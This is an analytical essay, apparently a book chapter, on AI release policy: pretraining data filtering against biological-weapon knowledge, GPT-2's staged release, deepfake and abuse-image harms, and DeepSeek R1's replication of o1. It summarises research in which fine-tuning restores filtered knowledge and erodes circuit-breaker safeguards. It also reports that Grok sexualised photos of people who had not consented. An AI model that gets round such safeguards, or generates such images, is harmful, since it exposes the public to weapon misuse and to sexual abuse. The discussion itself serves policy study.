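In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, so any protection has to be in the weights.

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place by filtering its training text.

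Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the strict version, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder version, used for the final phase of training, a small AI model checked each flagged document and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

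The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. To avoid testing for dangerous knowledge directly, they used questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these, and did no better than guessing when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. The researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects. But they deliberately removed too much text rather than too little, and some of the discarded biology would have been useful to students and doctors.

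O'Brien and colleagues next tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The main alternative they tested, called circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Its protection wore off quickly even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

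But when the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as readily as an ordinary model would be expected to. An AI agent that can search the web might find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the user could have searched too, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which a capable model could explain a difficult paper and connect it with others. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use supplied passages, but none of the researchers' defences withstood supplied passages combined with retraining.

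There are two further reasons for caution. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. The retraining also took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a government or well-funded group could put in far more computing time. A developer can at least run such attacks before release, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

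A closed model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a separate database that contains it. This is close to what the NSABB wanted in 2011, and a company that already checks its customers and records their requests is better placed to arrange it than the two journals were.

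### Controlling the data

Developers have also tried filtering the training data of models that learn from DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released the weights of one such model, Evo 2, in 2025. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and propose new sequences. The developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data and found that, as intended, the model performed poorly on them.

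The protection held only partly. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. They recovered some of the missing predictive ability, even for a virus they had left out of the retraining, although the predictions were still weak. They could do this because the sequences are already in public databases. Leaving data out of one model does little to stop a skilled user who can download it and add it back.

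Some biologists therefore want to control the most hazardous data at the source. In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University wrote in *Science* to propose Biosecurity Data Levels, a system modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use the small share that could teach a model most about what makes a pathogen dangerous. At the higher levels, they would also need a secure computing system. Such controls would work best for data that nobody has published yet.

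Withholding looks more promising for pathogen research than for hacking. A model that can write and repair ordinary programs has already learned much of what it needs to find security flaws, so a developer could hardly filter out that skill without making the model worse at programming. Developers can also have models practise attacks on software and see within seconds whether they worked, which provides a steady supply of new training data. Testing an idea in biology requires an experiment, which may take months and require a specialised laboratory. The most hazardous data are therefore scarce and come from relatively few laboratories, many of which depend on government grants.

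Defending against pathogens also requires far fewer people to have hazardous data than defending software does. Every hospital and small business has software to protect and may want an AI model to look for its weaknesses, but hospitals can treat influenza patients without knowing how to make the virus more dangerous. Leaked biological information is also harder to use than a hacking tool, which can do damage on the day someone downloads it.

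But vaccine researchers need some of this data, and many of them work in countries that would have no say in an American or British system. A laboratory outside the system could also publish what the system withholds. Controlled access would need an organisation that foreign scientists trust to decide who may use the data, and to decide quickly enough to help in an outbreak, but in 2012 no agency would take on that job for two papers.

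## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released its new language model, GPT-2, in stages, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. Before the public had the full model, OpenAI shared it with a few research groups it chose. The case is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 could do little more than write passable paragraphs. By May 2024 a programmer with a rented server could retrain its smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). But outsiders copied GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it and recorded how much time and money they needed, which makes the case a rare direct test of whether withholding a model is futile once its method is public.

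### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, so the model could continue almost any passage. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story about a biologist from the University of La Paz.

OpenAI published a paper on the method and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists the uses the lab feared: fake news, emails impersonating real people, and abusive social media posts in bulk. Some staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, and expected other laboratories to publish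 similar models soon. OpenAI admitted in the announcement that it was not sure the decision was right.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Final report and a stronger detector |

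OpenAI set the timetable for releasing GPT-2 after deciding to withhold it. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the date of the final stage.

Four institutions studied the model in the meantime. Cornell tested whether people believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute examined whether extremists could use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect its text. Under the sharing agreement, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

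### Credulous readers and imperfect detectors

The Cornell researchers first gave people fake news stories that a person had picked from the model's better attempts. About 66% found the stories from the 355-million version credible. Around 75% found those from the two largest versions credible, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a second study, a program selected the stories, as a spammer would, and the researchers measured credibility out of 10. According to OpenAI, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. People who noticed errors or missing sources often excused them because the story seemed plausible.

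OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to publish the largest model. That is a sensible way to judge how much harm one more release would add. But a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can make a large total change through small increases without ever asking whether that total is safe.

At Middlebury, researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each.

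Machine-written text is harder to detect on social media than in a balanced test. OpenAI's best detector correctly classified about 95% of texts when half were from the largest model and half were human. A social media company would have far more human text to check. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine articles, so about five out of six flagged articles are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Less accurate detectors can still help to identify suspicious accounts. Middlebury found that one existing detector missed most extremist fakes but almost never flagged human writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two in a hundred of its posts were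 flagged.

OpenAI's staff also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February. This talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and staff found no sign that anyone had written code for an attack. So the publicity about a dangerous model probably created an attention hazard, though apparently a small one.

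### Copies made by students

OpenAI's paper left out many details, but other groups could get the hardware needed to train GPT-2. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching organisation fast.ai, pointed out that GPT-2 had only about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics chips. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size version.

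In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described his attempt to replicate the model in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used this kind of model. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google let him use its specialised chips for free. The final training took about a week on those chips. He said he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

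Leahy spoke with OpenAI staff for an hour, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who changed his mind. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which he published six days after announcing his plan, Leahy stood by most of his original case for release. But he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

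The model also performed poorly, scoring 109 on one standard test where lower is better, compared with 8.6 for OpenAI's. Leahy wrote in his *Addendum* that he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but different training settings, because he didn't know all of theirs. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. A commenter called his restraint symbolic for this reason, and Leahy agreed.

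Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in replicating GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported in *OpenGPT-2* that its scores were similar to those of OpenAI's model on most tests. Neither student had worked on language models before. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google again supplied the computing for free. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

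The students showed that a published method and a modest budget could be enough, but they also had help from the code and settings of Grover, a fake news generator that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study defences. Leahy worked mostly from OpenAI's paper and got the details wrong. He thought the mistakes would be easy to fix, so the missing details might have protected GPT-2 for only a few more weeks. Both projects also depended on Google's generosity, which a forum spammer would have been less likely to receive.

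Withholding GPT-2 therefore did delay public access to a model of the full size, though by about six months instead of the nearly nine that OpenAI had scheduled. Several groups could have ended the delay earlier but chose not to. One group's release was enough to end it for everyone, and after that OpenAI was mainly withholding its own copy. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give researchers a complete test case.

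### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their framework partly in response to this argument. They ask whether publishing research will do more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse. They leave out every other benefit of science, so an unfavourable answer is a reason for caution but doesn't settle whether to publish.

Under the framework, publication adds little for attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. Other attackers can use the discovery only if they read research, understand it and have everything else they need. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the researchers publish. A new insight helps strong teams that had nearly made the discovery themselves, code helps weaker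 programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders also gain little from information they can't use or already know, such as a warning about an obvious danger. The next factors in the framework are how many more people will start working on a defence because of the publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

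By these criteria, software flaws are good candidates for disclosure. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own. The software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and the public soon afterwards.

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from this tradition. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics replied that "security through obscurity" doesn't work, and Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Programmers can fix software in about that time, but nobody knew how long newspaper readers would need to become harder to fool, or whether they would.

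Shevlane and Dafoe's main objection to the borrowing is that AI often exploits people's habits and institutions, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which society could hardly give up. A company could try to detect fake voices, but it might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real callers as fake. Telling people to be suspicious of what they read may also stop them believing what is true.

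Physical objects can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed computer security's custom of publishing flaws, but locks are slow and expensive to fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is strongest for fraud and propaganda. It applies less well to models that find software flaws, because programmers can patch them. However, a model may find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

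### The framework applied to GPT-2

The attackers most likely to gain from GPT-2's weights were spammers and small propaganda groups with some programming skill. Governments could probably train their own model, and the people OpenAI watched on forums seemed unable to use one. Even the spammers and small propaganda groups would have gained little at first, because producing convincing text in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, and they would still have needed accounts to post it from. Social media companies already looked for fake accounts by checking their internet addresses, timing and connections, which works whether a person or a model writes the posts.

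Defenders gained something too, but they didn't necessarily need the weights. The sample texts OpenAI published in May were enough to train a detector, and its partners could study the full model privately. The best defences were partial, and there was no quick way to make readers less credulous. On security alone, publishing the weights probably helped attackers slightly more than it helped defenders. But programmers had used the smaller versions for grammar correction and code completion, and academics could study the model's biases. The risks were small enough that these benefits seem to justify the release.

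The framework is less useful for predicting how long a secret will last, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the chance that another research group will publish. Publication by another group ended the delay in GPT-2's case.

### A false alarm and a rehearsal

Many researchers thought in 2019 that the alarm was misplaced, and some called it a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and harmful to research. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) describes how Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff behind the decision, later compared it to betting on a market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined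 future risks to justify present policy.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak support for either side. OpenAI drew its conclusion before the full official model had been public for a day, so the observations mostly concerned smaller versions. Staff could watch public forums but not intelligence agencies or careful criminals. One would also expect an absence of misuse whether the model was harmless or withholding it had worked. OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it did not specify how much misuse or which findings.

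The staged release still had some value as a rehearsal. Hugging Face, the Grover team and the Israeli company AI21 Labs also held back larger models for a time, and OpenAI gave other developers a sharing agreement they could adapt. OpenAI also learned that negotiating access separately with each partner was slow, and that laboratories knew too little about one another's unpublished work to coordinate. But a false alarm about a weak model may have made later warnings easier to dismiss.

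A harder problem for staged release is that studying a weak version of a model may not prepare people for a strong one, as OpenAI's detection tests suggest. In one set of tests, a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was about 99% accurate on that model but only about 79% accurate on the largest. Detectors trained on the largest model's text were at least 96% accurate on all four sizes. Defenders who had practised only on the smallest model, released in February, would have been poorly prepared for the largest, released in November. However, early samples from the largest model let them practise on its text without having the model.

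*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages, which can range from weeks to years, as an investment in monitoring and research. It also warns of leaks. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering supervised access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time.

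When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an interface, as most leading American developers later did with their strongest language models. OpenAI could reverse this kind of release, unlike any of GPT-2's four stages.

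## Image generators: a capability released openly from the start

OpenAI's tests of GPT-2 detectors suggested that practice against a weak model may not prepare people for a strong one. Fake images offer a longer test, because the public has had increasingly good tools for making them since 2017. If gradual open release prepares society for more capable tools, it should have done so with image generators.

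### From shared code to a request typed on X

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Other users soon shared code for doing the same. The process needed hundreds of pictures of the victim and hours on a gaming computer, so the first victims were mostly celebrities. In 2019 an app called DeepNude could turn one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating. That year the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online for *The State of Deepfakes* and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography, so the main misuse of later, better tools was already clear.

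The next step was software that draws a picture from a written description. OpenAI announced one generator, DALL·E 2, in April 2022. It kept the model on its own servers, admitted users gradually and filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. On 22 August, four and a half months later, the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a roughly comparable model that ran on a good home computer. Many designers, hobbyists and researchers adopted it. But users could also remove its content filter and retrain it on any pictures they liked.

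For version 2, released that November, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data. Many users disliked the result and kept using the old version, which the company could not recall. Filtering may work for a first release, as O'Brien and colleagues hoped to show with biology, but filtering a later version has little effect while the first is still in circulation.

In 2025 Google and OpenAI released hosted generators that made realistic video with sound, and other developers published the weights of several video models. At the end of December, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a feature that let people on the social network X alter a stranger's photograph by typing a request. People could now fake an intimate picture by typing one sentence, whereas in 2017 doing so had required patience and some technical skill.

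### Detectors and labels

Websites were the first to respond. Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned face-swapped pornography in February 2018, about two months after the press first reported on it, but much of the trade moved to specialist sites and messaging apps.

Detection software has struggled to keep up with new generators. In 2020 Facebook ran a contest to detect face-swapped video, with more than 2,000 entrants. The winning program was right about 65% of the time on clips it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that people were sharing in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. The detectors scored 45% lower on images and 50% lower on video than they had on older tests, on a scale where guessing earns half marks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists.

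Most people now know that deepfakes exist, but they can't reliably pick one out. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* and found that people judged correctly about 55% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing.

Developers can also mark a picture when their software makes it, with a signed record attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the image. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. A mark is useful only if someone checks for it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked video from OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it did so in a description that few would open.

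The European Union's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes this duty as covering sound, images, video and text. According to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the transition period ended only on 2 December 2026. Companies now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. That should lead more large companies to mark their content, but somebody running an open model at home can still leave the mark out.

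### What the counts of abuse material measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. Its analysts began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with 2026 figures from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The still-image counts for 2024 and 2025 are the published totals minus the videos.

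| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not in the published figure |

The number of still images fell in 2025 while the number of videos grew more than 260-fold. The combined total rose by about 14%, so neither count alone shows the overall change. IWF's analysts think people making this material may have switched to video when open video models appeared.

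These figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts looked and what the public reported. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is, so they probably misclassify some realistic fakes as photographs. Analysts also can't see material on private devices or in encrypted groups. The figures are better evidence of the fakes' increasing realism than of their number.

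The American numbers are larger and much easier to misread. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from technology companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year came from scanning training data for its own models. None of those 380,000 concerned AI-generated material, and many were false alarms. Companies said that a user had generated or possessed such material in only about 7,000 of the year's reports, roughly 0.5%. Another 30,000 or so described attempts to make it from an uploaded file.

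Smaller counts measure the harm more directly. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025, many of whom knew the offender. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes may not have involved AI. The offenders are often children too. In a Spanish case that IWF describes, 20 girls came forward as victims and police identified 11 boys. In South Korea, more than 80% of the people arrested over a wave of fakes in 2024 were teenagers.

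According to the IWF, open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who make abuse material, because no company can see what the offenders do with them. Some of their forums ban members who try to use hosted generators, for fear that the company could identify them. Monitoring by a hosted service therefore deters at least some serious offenders.

### Grok, a hosted generator

Many other people were willing to use a hosted generator in public. Grok's image-editing feature appeared on X on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, and users immediately began asking it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. Using AI to help classify the sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that showed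 children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The New York Times (2026) made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the campaign group behind the 3 million estimate counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group also did not look at the original photographs or establish whether anyone had consented. The estimate for children implies only about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, which the group's method does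 not support. Even if only a small fraction of the 3 million images were abusive, that would be a very large amount of abuse for a single product in 11 days.

Keeping Grok's weights private did not prevent any of this, since the company that controlled access chose to offer the feature to everyone. But it did let the company limit the feature to paying users on 9 January and add technical blocks on 14 January. Stability AI could do neither with Stable Diffusion. Grok's restrictions were late and incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, it still produced sexualised pictures, even after they told it that the people shown did not consent.

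Governments moved faster than they had before. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, nine months later (Ofcom, 2026).

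### Up to nine years from harm to law

Most laws against this abuse came long after the first victims. The table shows how many years each law came after December 2017, when the press first reported face-swapped pornography, and after the release of Stable Diffusion.

| Law | Took effect | Years after first face-swaps | Years after Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: crime to share fake intimate images | July 2019 | 1.6 | (3 years before) |
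| UK: crime to share them | January 2024 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| US Take It Down Act: federal crime to publish them | May 2025 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| US Take It Down Act: platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a complaint | May 2026 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| EU: ban on AI systems that make them | December 2026 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

Virginia showed that a legislature could act quickly. But a state law against sharing could do little about an anonymous user in another country, and it did not restrict the tools. British law has covered realistic fake photographs of abused children since the 1990s, but offenders ignored it. Britain has since made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such material, and developing a model designed for that purpose carries up to five years in prison.

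The EU ban is the most ambitious of these laws because it covers the software as well as the pictures. It applies to systems built to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, systems that lack adequate protection against that use, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

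It is too early to tell whether the ban works. Regulators will struggle to reach sites hosted outside the EU, and many national authorities may not have the necessary powers, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The same article quotes the campaigner Belén Luna Sanz, who objects to requiring victims to show that they are identifiable in the picture. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or should have enforced existing ones, since the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to reduce such risks.

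### The election fakes that people expected

While women and girls were suffering this abuse, much of the public debate was about fake videos of politicians, which have so far done less damage than people feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral AI fakes during the 2024 British general election and 11 during that year's European and French elections, but no evidence that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They added that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

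Experiments suggest one reason is that liars could already deceive people in writing. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, showed people an invented political scandal as video, audio or text, and the video deceived them about as often as the text did.

The evidence is limited because measuring the effect of viral fakes on votes is harder than counting them, and a small effect could decide a close election. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing vote-rigging spread online. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the cause. These studies also predate the video generators of 2025.

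### Who can defend themselves, and who pays

Supporters of gradual release can point to signs that governments adapted. Ofcom could act against X within two weeks because Parliament had already passed the Online Safety Act, and European lawmakers had years of cases to learn from. If the generators of 2025 had been the first anyone had seen, governments would probably have done worse.

But scepticism, the adaptation that gradual release was most likely to produce, protects people only from harms that depend on belief. A voter who suspects a fake can ignore it, and a political party has staff to rebut it. A girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her is hardly better off if they all know it is fake. She can't replace her face as a software company replaces faulty code. Shevlane and Dafoe had this kind of problem in mind when they doubted that habits and institutions could be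 patched. Labels don't help her much either. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that transparency, or removing a picture after the damage is done, is far from enough.

Widespread scepticism may help some offenders. The IWF warns that defendants could dismiss genuine evidence of abuse as AI-generated, although such arguments are still rare.

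Developers, app stores and platforms could have reduced the harm most easily, but for years they had little legal reason to. Victims had to find the pictures, report them and hope they would be removed. Families still carry some of the burden, since the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency now encourage parents not to post photographs of their children publicly. The Take It Down Act shifts part of the work to platforms, although a victim must first discover the picture and complain. The EU ban shifts more of it to the companies that make the tools.

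Keeping Stable Diffusion private would not have prevented all this, because face-swapping code was already public and another developer would probably have released a similar model within a year or two. Whether that extra time would have reduced the total harm depends on what prompts governments to act. American senators introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, after schoolboys had made fake nudes of their classmates. If laws come only after such cases, a later release mostly delays both the harm and the law. But legislators could have acted sooner, since Deeptrace had published its count three years before Stable Diffusion came out. Stability AI could also have filtered explicit images out of the first version instead of the second.

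## Reasoning models: how DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, and how far open models lag

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. An openly downloadable rival to OpenAI's language model o1-preview took about as long to appear. OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before it answers, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which worked in much the same way, and a paper on how to train it.

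OpenAI withheld o1's chain of thought as well as its weights, although customers who used the model through OpenAI's API paid for the hidden text. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and didn't want to show users reasoning that it had not trained the model to keep acceptable. It also mentioned "competitive advantage", since a rival could have used the reasoning as training data.

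### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3, a large language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. They gave it problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions with a known result and programming tasks that software could test. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, a program rewarded the correct ones, and training made the better attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. The first version, R1-Zero, was given no worked solutions to imitate.

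The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about which attempts were better. The problems therefore have to be hard but within reach, and the base model has to be good enough to solve some of them by luck.

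R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work more often. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December. R1 was slightly behind on competitive programming and far behind on a test of factual knowledge, with 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because using o1 from mainland China was difficult. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

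The 130-day lag is measured from the release of o1-preview. R1 came only 34 days after the December version of o1, which it roughly matched in maths. DeepSeek had let users try a preview of R1 in November, about ten weeks after o1-preview, but had not released the weights.

### What o1's existence gave away

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the company learned from o1. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 would rank among the top 500 American students on the AIME. Rivals could infer that the approach worked, that it justified using a lot of computing power, and that maths and programming were good places to start. They still had to work out the algorithm and the settings.

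Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, moved just as quickly. In Moonshot's own tests, its early model k0-math roughly matched o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on maths, KrASIA reported. In January 2025 Moonshot announced a stronger model, k1.5, with scores close to o1's. Like DeepSeek, it used fairly simple reinforcement learning, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders suspected OpenAI had used for o1. The two companies reached this level in the same month, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement helped both, though they may have been close already.

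### Published methods, staff and stolen weights

DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it cannot have copied the algorithm from o1. The R1 paper then described a method that others could follow. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. OpenAI's silence therefore protected its method for about four months, until one competitor chose to publish, as the Brown students had with GPT-2.

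People carry knowledge between companies too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several people on R1's author list had already left DeepSeek. One of them, Luo Fuli, later led work on Xiaomi's open-weight models. There is less evidence that staff took o1's secrets to China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

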